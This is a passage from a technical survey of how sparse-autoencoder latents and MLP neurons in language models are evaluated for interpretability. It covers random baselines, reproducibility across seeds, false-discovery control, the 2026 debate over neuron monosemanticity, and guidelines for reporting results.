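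The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues limited movement more tightly, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 at a cosine of 0.9 and 0.68 at 0.95. It was 0.56 when directions from the same random starting distribution were not allowed to move.

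They read the small drop under tighter limits as a sign that an SAE can pass the editing test without finding meaningful directions. But the larger drop when movement stops completely suggests that the small movements matter, and the SAE may learn something real through them. The experiment can't show which reading is correct.

Chanin's entirely random SAE provides a clearer baseline. It scored lower than the released SAE on all six benchmarks he tried, so the benchmarks do measure some effect of training. But the random SAE still did well on probing. It scored 0.744, compared with 0.858 for the released SAE and the 0.5 expected from guessing, so random latents achieved about two-thirds of the released SAE's improvement over guessing. With thousands of latents to choose from, a few will track almost any concept by chance. The equivalent baseline for a neuron is a random direction in the same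 layer, which Goodfire's 2026 study of neurons also used.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Another option is to train the SAE normally but randomise the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the original. They kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) in some versions and randomised them in others.

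For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents and then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the latent. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. The result for the smallest model fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

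A random network can produce clear latents because the text already has structure. If "Thursday" always enters the network as the same vector, traces of that vector will remain in later layers, and an SAE can learn a latent that "the word Thursday" accurately describes. Heap and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by replacing every token's embedding in a trained model with fresh noise at each occurrence. No word then had a consistent vector, and the interpretability scores fell close to chance.

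The "Thursday" latent may well stand for one concept, so the interpretability score may still measure clarity accurately. But the result shows that a latent can be clear without reflecting anything the network learned in training. A researcher who wants to explain how a model reasons also needs evidence that the latent reflects something the model learned.

A different measurement did separate the networks. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

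$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "Thursday" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way. High entropy doesn't show that a latent has a clear meaning, though, because one that mixes eight unrelated words also has 3 bits. The version with noise for embeddings had high entropy throughout.

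### Repeated runs

If an SAE finds features that are really in the model, a second SAE trained on the same model should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others.

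Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 in a detection test. Its counterpart in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE might never have found the first latent.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, asks whether SAEs that behave alike contain the same latents. It varies the amount of training data and compares each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens, using the same definition of a shared latent. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

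| Training tokens | Shared latents, ReLU | Shared latents, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Behaviour converged much sooner. For one ReLU setting, loss recovered was 99.3% after 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million. Several other benchmark scores were also close to their final values, and some rose and fell as the data grew. Similar scores are therefore poor evidence that two sets of latents match.

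In the 5-million-token BatchTopK SAE, more latents had recognisable partners than the 2% that counted as shared. The encoder and decoder pairings agreed on the partner for 67% of latents, but the directions were usually too different to count as shared. Part of that agreement may come from the starting weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the partners have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. If they started from the same weights, runs with different starting weights would probably share even fewer latents.

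Similarity between runs needs a baseline too, because matching each feature to its closest counterpart will find some similarity even in noise. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, also calculates the average best-match similarity between two random dictionaries of equal size. It tests its main claims on equations held back during development, with the predictions and scoring rules fixed beforehand.

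Repeated training and repeated measurement show different sources of noise. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses separate sets of random seeds for training its SAEs and for the random choices in each measurement. Chanin scored the same SAE five times to measure the noise from measurement alone. He calculated that single scores for two SAEs should differ by at least 0.016 on automated interpretability, and by at least 0.086 on spurious correlation removal with 500 latents, before the difference is treated as real.

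The interpretability figure applies to a sample of 1,000 latents. With 200 latents, Chanin's repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.010. Korznikov and colleagues also used 200 latents, and scored each SAE once. If their test was about as noisy, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is roughly two standard deviations of the difference between two scores, which is borderline evidence that the trained SAE was better.

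### Limiting false discoveries

Suppose a researcher looks for latents related to sentiment in an SAE with 32,768 latents and accepts any that pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. Even if none of them were related to sentiment, about 1,600 would pass. Geneticists have the same problem when they test thousands of genes, and statisticians have developed ways to control the proportion of false discoveries.

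Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies one of these, called Model-X knockoffs. The method gives every latent a fake counterpart, its knockoff, which works rather like a placebo. A knockoff has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents as the original, but the program that generates it never sees the sentiment labels. A classifier then learns to predict sentiment from the latents and knockoffs together. If it gives latent $j$ the weight $\beta_j$ and its knockoff the weight $\tilde\beta_j$, the latent's score is

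$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A latent that adds nothing about sentiment is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many large positive scores are due to luck. For a target of 10% false discoveries, the method selects every latent with $W_j \ge t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of latents with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of latents with } W_j \ge t} \le 0.1$$

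Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, 4,096 sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active of an SAE's 32,768 latents. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had scores of −0.158 or below.

The guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 could be false. It also depends on the knockoffs imitating the latents accurately. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents followed a Gaussian distribution, but SAE latents are zero most of the time, so the true error rate could be higher than 10%. Starting with the most active latents may also have excluded rare ones that matter.

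Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the rest is too strong, because a latent can fail when the test is too weak to detect its effect, and a latent could reliably detect film titles without helping to predict sentiment. Passing the test also doesn't show that a latent has one meaning. A latent that fired on both praise and French text could pass because of the praise. The method detects only association, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the latent.

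### What SAE researchers answer

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their data support that distinction. They compared trained SAEs with frozen baselines 30 times across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. With three runs per SAE, some differences may have been too small to detect. In two of the three layers, all the editing scores lay between about 0.48 and 0.54, so that test could show little difference between trained SAEs and baselines.

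Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, two SAEs can differ and both be useful. This is a good argument for using SAEs to explore a model, but not to certify one, because a dangerous feature missing from one SAE may appear in another.

A more ambitious defence is that the latents that matter do reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs.

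Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Switching off the unstable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Descriptions of unstable latents more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, while those of stable latents more often mentioned phrases and groups of related meanings.

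Together, the unstable latents covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise, but each SAE divided that part up differently. Claims about single latents in such a region are therefore not reproducible, although the set of directions as a whole is.

This is the best evidence that SAEs find something real, and it also helps researchers choose reliable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear and trained new SAEs from them. After brief further training, these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs.

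However, a latent can reappear in every run and still have an unclear meaning. The pressure towards sparsity stopped the latent for words starting with S from firing on "short". That pressure is the same in every run, so many SAEs may learn the same gap. An unstable latent with a small average effect can still be important, since it may stand for something rare.

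## How clean are the neurons of language models? The dispute of 2026

Unlike SAE latents, neurons don't have to be trained separately, so two people who study the same model are looking at the same components and can check each other's descriptions. This advantage matters little if most neurons mix several concepts, but in autumn 2026 researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that most neurons in modern language models don't. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

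Supporters and critics quote similar-sounding figures (90%, 92.2%, 95%, 73% and 18%), but each is a percentage of something different. Only the 90% figure directly concerns how many meanings a neuron has.

### Counting jobs

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata describes preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Each sign of a neuron's activation is called a pole, so a gated neuron has two. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

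Counting poles is sensible because a neuron's positive and negative activations can have quite different effects, but a percentage of poles is not a percentage of neurons. If 90% of poles have one function, and a neuron's two poles are independent in this respect, then 81% of neurons have one function at each pole. Those two functions may be unrelated, and switching off the whole neuron removes both.

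For comparison, Cammarata cites two results from 2023. In the one-layer model of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a human rater's scale, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In OpenAI's automated study of GPT-2 XL, 1.7% of neurons counted as well explained. The increase from these results to 90% can't be credited to the neurons alone, because the models, the tools and the criteria all changed. Cammarata credits both better tools and newer models.

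The essay has many caveats, including that the share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, on the layer, and on what the auditor accepts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata finds that including weaker activations mostly adds related things like these and seldom makes a neuron illegible.

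There is no settled definition of a "weak" activation. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on 10 tokens of a text, at strength 4 on 90 others, and below 1 on the remaining 9,900. An auditor who reads the top 1% of activations sees all 100 of the stronger tokens, while one who reads everything above half the maximum sees only the first 10. If the other 90 have a different subject, the first auditor finds that the neuron responds to two subjects and the second finds only one. Cammarata is somewhat against fixing a standard cut-off for all neurons and prefers to trust the range that each neuron has learned. That may be the better way to understand a particular neuron, but it makes a percentage calculated over many neurons hard for others to reproduce.

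The tools also make mistakes. One flagged "unrelated jobs" in the Titanic neuron, but a closer look showed that the neuron often fired where the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata reports that apparent extra jobs almost always have a similar explanation, and that in small samples examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. However, rechecking neurons that seem mixed can only raise the share counted as clean. A fair audit would also recheck neurons that seem clean, since a describer can miss a meaning as easily as invent one.

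Cammarata doubts that a single cleanliness score matters much. The essay kept a rough score because early reviewers felt lost without one, but it is only a broad indication, which nobody should optimise or hold to too tightly. Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% can't be used to check that score, because they counted cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once.

### Why different things share a neuron

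Cammarata thinks it is more important to know why several things share a neuron. Under superposition, a network groups concepts because they rarely interfere with each other, so knowing one of a neuron's meanings barely helps in guessing the rest. Cammarata proposes a different process, recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and during training extends to others that develop from it, and then to others that develop from those. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

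The neuron's history makes sense of it, though anyone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. But a chain of small steps can link things that have little in common, as in the word game that turns "cat" into "dog" one letter at a time, and it is easy to find such a chain between almost any two meanings after the fact. A stronger test would be to predict which meaning a half-trained neuron will pick up next, and check whether the predictions are better than predictions made for a different neuron.

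The explanation changes little for someone who wants to use the neuron to detect "iy", because it will still activate on "do it yourself". It matters more for research strategy, because if neurons group related things, researchers can study them directly without first training an SAE to separate them.

In the essay's opening argument, the most direct evidence against superposition comes from vision models. Researchers who first studied InceptionV1 could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and now judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had one for each kind.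 If having too few neurons forced networks to combine unrelated concepts, many neurons in the small versions should have responded to arbitrary mixtures of them.

This is good evidence about InceptionV1, though it rests on judgements made in one research effort about what is easy to interpret. Language models have far more to represent. Linsefors gives separate reasons for not expecting superposition in their MLP neurons: interference would cause too much noise if superposition were everywhere, correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved, and the residual stream needs the compression much more. A Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into parts also produced fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. Even if Linsefors is right, neurons could still have several meanings, since Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons in models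 where superposition was impossible.

### Removing the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues published a companion paper in November 2026 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer is divided into many small networks called experts, and a component called the router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token.

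For each token in each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations and raised the loss by 2.9% compared with the same model before pruning. The selection changes from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that the model would work without 92.2% of its neurons.

If the original loss were 2.0, the average increase would be 0.058. That is a small change if it is spread evenly over the text. But the average would be the same if the whole increase came from one token in a hundred. The loss on those tokens would then rise by 5.8, which cuts the probability of the correct token to about a three-hundredth of what it was.

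More importantly, sparsity does not show that a neuron represents a single concept. The neuron that responded to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text could fire strongly on all four and be silent elsewhere. This kind of pruning would keep it whenever it mattered, even though it represents four concepts.

The result bears on clarity indirectly. If weak activations contribute little to the model's predictions, a description of the neuron can leave them out and lose little, and a researcher who understands the strong activations understands most of what the neuron does on that kind of text. The rest of Tigges and colleagues' argument depends on this step.

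### More neurons in larger models

The pruning figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token, whereas the original experiment fixed the share of neurons to keep.

Six of the models were mixtures of experts and the other 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole MLP. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

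| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed grew about 20-fold. The falling share supports the view that a larger model's neurons are more specialised. But the rising number makes it impractical to explain a prediction by listing the neurons behind it, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for one token.

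inneratom-ai also recalculated the figure for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched, so its neurons appear in neither the 320 nor the 4,096. With those neurons counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. The arithmetic fits a shared expert with 512 neurons:

$$\frac{320 + 512}{4{,}096 + 512} \approx 18\%$$

When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. So the original description of the expert neurons was accurate, but 7.8% understates the share for the whole model.

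Another objection in the study is that expert neurons look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, only when researchers measure them on the tokens that the router sends them. A neuron whose expert receives only recipes can't fire on legal text, whatever its weights are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar vectors, and the neurons looked almost as selective as with the router's sorting.

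That is a reason not to credit the selectivity to the neurons alone, especially when comparing them with neurons in dense models. It is a weaker objection to using the neurons, because the router is also present whenever the model runs. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tried the k-means check on Goodfire's model. The same explanation may not apply there, because the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

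The post measures how many neurons a model needs, so it doesn't refute Cammarata's 90% figure, despite its title. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if each one stood for a single concept. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

### Modes and random directions

Tigges and colleagues come closest to measuring clarity by counting "modes". They look first at a neuron's role in the computation and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. For a given firing, they trace which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used the output. They then group these small circuits, and each group is a mode.

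Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for the overwhelming majority of the causal effect. They report that the rest have a few modes, and acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Grouping by circuit can merge inputs that look unrelated. A neuron that helps the model end both letters and computer programs would have one mode if the same later neurons used its output in the same way. Grouping by circuit can also split inputs that look alike, if the model handles them through different neurons. The number of modes therefore again depends on the grain, meaning how similar two circuits must be to belong to the same group.

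Which mode counts as "dominant" also depends on the weighting. Suppose one mode produces 97% of a neuron's effect in ordinary text and another produces 3%. The second mode's share may be small because it has little effect each time it occurs, or because it has a large effect but occurs rarely. A monitoring team could ignore a mode whose effect is always small, but not one whose effect is rare and large.

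A method that looks for a few modes may find them in anything, so Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline. A neuron's activation is one coordinate of the layer's activation vector. A random direction gives a weighted sum of all the coordinates, with randomly chosen weights, and researchers can analyse that sum as if it were a neuron's activation. Having few modes would be particular to neurons if random directions had many more, but if random directions had just as few, the result would reflect the method.

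This baseline is a good way to test whether the model's own axes are better than arbitrary ones, but beating it is weak evidence that neurons are clean. A random direction mixes thousands of neurons, so even a neuron with four unrelated meanings should look clean beside it. To show that the method can count meanings, researchers could add together the activations of two neurons with known, unrelated functions and check that the method finds two modes.

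### What the descriptions predict

Goodfire's remaining figures concern written descriptions of neurons. AI agents wrote these after running experiments on each neuron, and a judge model then tried to predict when the neuron would fire. The judge was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text, so its precision in ordinary text is unknown.

The 73% is the share of the restorable damage from ablation that activations simulated from a description could undo. Suppose, using invented figures, that ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.10, of which 0.08 is restorable. Undoing 73% of the restorable part then lowers the loss by about 0.058, or 58% of the total damage. This test is more demanding than detection because the simulation has to predict how strongly the neuron activates as well as when.

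The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that a description has captured something that drives the neuron, because a vague description would give an agent little to work with. But it can't show that nothing else drives the neuron. For the neuron that fires strongly on French contracts and weakly on recipes, an agent could write a contract that makes it fire very strongly without discovering that it also fires on recipes.

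Tigges and colleagues focus on activations above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which occur on about 60,000 of every million tokens. They chose this range because neurons have most of their effect there, and they found that stronger activations were more important to the model and easier to describe.

Independent evidence supports the distinction between strong and weak activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) evaluated neurons alongside the features of transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a few active units at a time. Its test, a sort eval, measures how well a judge can tell one component's activating examples from another's. In a late-middle layer of Gemma 3 4B, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations. When the examples came from the whole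 range, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores did.

In one case study, when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three polysemantic neurons in the layer studied and no neuron dedicated to the colour. Some transcoder features, each combining two to four neurons, did represent "red", but a researcher who examined the neurons one at a time would have found only mixtures of concepts.

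#### A phrase that neurons predict but don't represent

Shabalin and Piotrowski also supply an unusually clean example of the gap between prediction and meaning. They took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for neurons that could detect them. The neurons did very well, with an average AUC of 0.988. (AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random example with the phrase than to one without it.)

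The context that activated each selected component most strongly contained the target phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features, but almost never for neurons. The neurons fired enough on the target phrases to separate them from other text, but they fired most strongly on something else.

Mixture-of-experts models may be better in this respect, because they have many more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, 20.1% of the selected neurons passed the second check, which is still well below the transcoders' figure. This result suggests that the two sides may disagree partly because they have examined different models.

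### Neurons in circuits

The case for neurons began before Cammarata's essay. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues asked how many components a researcher needs to explain a behaviour. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs such as "The parents are" and "The parent is". For each input they measured $m$, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one.

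To test a circuit, they kept its components and set all the others to their average activations. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where $m_{\text{none}}$ is the value with every component set to its average. If the full model scores 4, the circuit alone 3.8 and the fully averaged model 0, the faithfulness is 95%. They also ran the reverse test, removing the circuit and keeping the rest. A good circuit should leave nothing behind, so the ideal value of this second measure, called completeness, is confusingly 0.

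About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two, were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, which is comparable to circuits built from SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because those comparisons treated the entries of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream as neurons. Circuits built from actual MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from those entries. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap with a better method for estimating each neuron's influence.

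This is strong evidence that researchers can trace computations through neurons, but it isn't evidence that each neuron has one meaning, because all the test sentences came from four grammatical templates. A neuron that responded to both plural nouns and Korean text would seem to respond only to plural nouns if the test included no Korean.

Results on ordinary text are less encouraging. In a later Goodfire study, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched 10 million prompts for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly mattered together. They then tested the groups on new prompts. A group passed if, within some set of layers, removing it substantially changed the model's prediction and keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons preserved the prediction.

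Groups of up to 128 neurons passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. When Shilov and colleagues required one group to account for at least twelve layers, coverage fell to 3.3%. Most prompts therefore remain unexplained, though the method could have missed some groups. For example, it covers only the final token of each prompt, so it misses computations spread over several positions.

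The successes are also mostly simple. Common phrases such as "each other" account for 42% of the groups Shilov and colleagues classified, while retrieval and computation together account for under 4%. The behaviours a safety team would most want to understand are probably harder to find this way than the choice of a word after "an".

Testing neurons one at a time can mislead. Six neurons make the model favour words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changes the prediction drastically, but removing any one changes almost nothing, because the others compensate. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would conclude that none of them contributed to this behaviour. Yet the strongest of the six produces most of the behaviour even when the other five are removed.

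The instability of learned dictionaries is another argument for using neurons as units. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points. In most of their comparisons, more than half of the features that reappeared in the second run were near-copies of individual neurons. When the transcoders had a million features, about 22,000 reappeared, close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles. They also found that pruned neurons with a small learned correction reconstructed the layer's output much less accurately than transcoders did, but preserved the model's predictions better. Apparently, the model doesn't use some of the variance that transcoders explain.

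### The text behind the figures

All of these results depend on the text that researchers ran through the model. testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but asks which prompts and documents it used, and proposes five kinds of text that would test it harder:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated puzzle with a hidden state
- random words strung together
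- tokens and sequences known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in later training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

The post also suggests that an explanation should, at minimum, help someone predict the model's behaviour better than they could by reading the prompt alone. A description such as "fires on requests for dangerous chemicals" may be accurate and still fail this test, because anyone reading the prompt can already see that it asks for dangerous chemicals.

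This objection points to missing evidence, and neurons might still turn out to be as legible on jailbreaks as on encyclopedia articles. But this is worth checking, because the top examples for a neuron in BERT suggested different meanings in different datasets, and Shilov and colleagues found that the groups they discovered depended on the text they searched. The fairest test would be to write descriptions from ordinary text and then, without changing them, measure how well they predict the same neurons' activations on all five kinds of text.

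The table sets out what each of the main figures counts:

| Figure | Unit counted | Activation range | Comparison | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% (Cammarata) | Neuron poles | Depends on the auditor's cut-off | Audits of older models in 2023 | Most poles have one main job |
| 92.2% removed, loss up 2.9% (Tigges and colleagues) | Activations of expert neurons | Strongest 7.8% kept | The same model, unpruned | A few strong activations do most of the work on each token |
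| One dominant mode in most neurons (Tigges and colleagues) | Neurons, with firings grouped by circuit | Firings weighted by causal effect | Random directions | Most neurons have one main role |
| 95% (Tigges and colleagues) | Passages judged correctly | Firing or not | Random text | Descriptions separate firing passages from typical text |
| 73% (Tigges and colleagues) | Restorable damage from ablation | Strong activations | A ceiling on what could be restored | Descriptions can partly replace strong activations |
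| 14,000 to 286,000 (inneratom-ai) | Neurons needed per token | Strongest, up to a 2.9% rise in loss | Smaller and larger Gemma 3 models | Larger models use more neurons at once |
| About 18% (inneratom-ai) | Active neurons, including the shared expert | Strongest expert neurons and all shared ones | 7.8% without the shared expert | The whole model is less sparse than its chosen experts |
| About 200 (Arora and colleagues) | Neurons in a circuit, counted at each token position | Any, ranked by influence | SAE latents | A small circuit can control one behaviour |
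| 10.3% (Shilov and colleagues) | Prompts partly explained by a group of neurons | Any, at the final token | 3% for a random baseline | Small groups of neurons carry out some common computations |

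## How to report an interpretability result

Researchers can spare readers work by stating what each figure they report measures. The figures in the 2026 dispute looked comparable until someone worked this out. An invented but typical claim is "Our readout explains 92% of neuron 417, which encodes legal language." This combines a claim about how well the readout fits with a claim about what the neuron represents, and readers can't check either.

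### What to state

| What to state | Error this prevents |
|---|---|
| The target, the exact formula and the comparison | Comparing scores that come from different calculations |
| The number of dictionary entries allowed ($k$), and the dictionary | Crediting the neuron with a good fit that many entries made easy |
| How the researchers chose components, and how many they examined | Taking the best example for a typical one |
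| The range of activations covered | Applying a description of the strongest activations to all of them |
| The text used to write the description, and the text used to test it | Taking a pattern in one dataset for the component's meaning |
| The grain, and whether the researchers fixed it in advance | Broadening the concept until every example fits |
| The spread across components as well as the mean | Overlooking a group of poor components behind a good average |
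| The score of a random baseline | Crediting the network with a result that random directions also give |
| The intervention, and the unrelated behaviour checked | Assuming that the model uses whatever correlates with a concept |
| Failures and unexplained cases | Assuming that the exceptions are few or harmless |

Most of these take only a sentence, because the researcher already knows the answer. Some need more care.

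An average over components depends on how much weight each one gets. Zhang and Wang measure a latent's "dominance", its share of the total activation on an input $x$:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

They evaluated hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents each. The ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input in the median SAE, and over 30% in some. The most dominant latents were also harder to interpret than the rest and more likely to duplicate another latent's direction.

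A paper can easily report both the share of an SAE's latents that are clear and the share of activation that comes from them. Suppose 10 of 10,000 latents are mixed, and those 10 supply 30% of the activation. Then 99.9% of the latents are clear, but they supply only 70% of the activation. The first figure matters more to someone searching the SAE for a rare concept, and the second to someone tracing how the model handles typical text.

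The spread of scores matters because very different sets of components can have the same mean. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) studies small networks with known features and scores each neuron by dividing its response to its strongest feature by the sum of its positive responses to all features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to two scores 0.5. A mean of 0.75 could come from an even split between these two kinds, or from neurons that all score 0.75.

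The paper plots the whole distribution for a model with 1,024 neurons, and the plot shows a distinct group at exactly 1. The paper counts neurons above 0.999 as monosemantic and calls that cut-off arbitrary. Readers who prefer a different cut-off can apply it to the plot.

The choice of test text can change which label fits a latent best. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined a latent that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms. Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, where 0.5 is chance. When they translated "living room" into 15 languages, the latent responded most to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. "The English phrase 'living room'" is therefore a better label than "living rooms", but the English test alone could not have shown this.

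The label may also be wrong from the start. Another latent in the same study picked out Italian topics with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Feldhus and Kopf (2025) warn in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that descriptions are very sensitive to the prompt and to the model that writes them. Researchers should report both, along with the model that judged the result.

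A test also needs enough cases in which the component fires. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, but on only about 0.01% of tokens overall. A test of 100 random tokens has a 99% chance of containing no firings. Any description that predicts no firing on those tokens would then score 100%, so the score is meaningless unless the researcher reports how many firings the test contained.

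Finally, readers need to know how much a score would change if the researcher simply ran the test again. If $s$ is the standard deviation of five repeated scores, Chanin's threshold for a real difference between two single scores is

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

This threshold was 0.035 for probing with a single latent in a version with five datasets, and 0.004 in a version with 113. A rise of 0.02 would be within the noise with five datasets but well outside it with 113. The thresholds come from one SAE, so they are a rough guide for other SAEs.

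### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The readout accounts for the variance | A score with its formula, $k$ and a random baseline | The readout may combine unrelated concepts |
| The description predicts firing | Tests on new text with near misses, and the rate at which the component fires | The description may list several meanings |
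| The component has one meaning at a stated grain | Examples from the whole activation range, judged at a grain fixed in advance | The model may not use the component for that concept |
| The component plays one causal role | Interventions that change the relevant behaviour and leave other behaviour alone | It may play another role in situations nobody tested |
| The description is complete | A search for exceptions in varied and hostile text, or a working replacement built from the description | Some exceptions may be too rare for the search to find |

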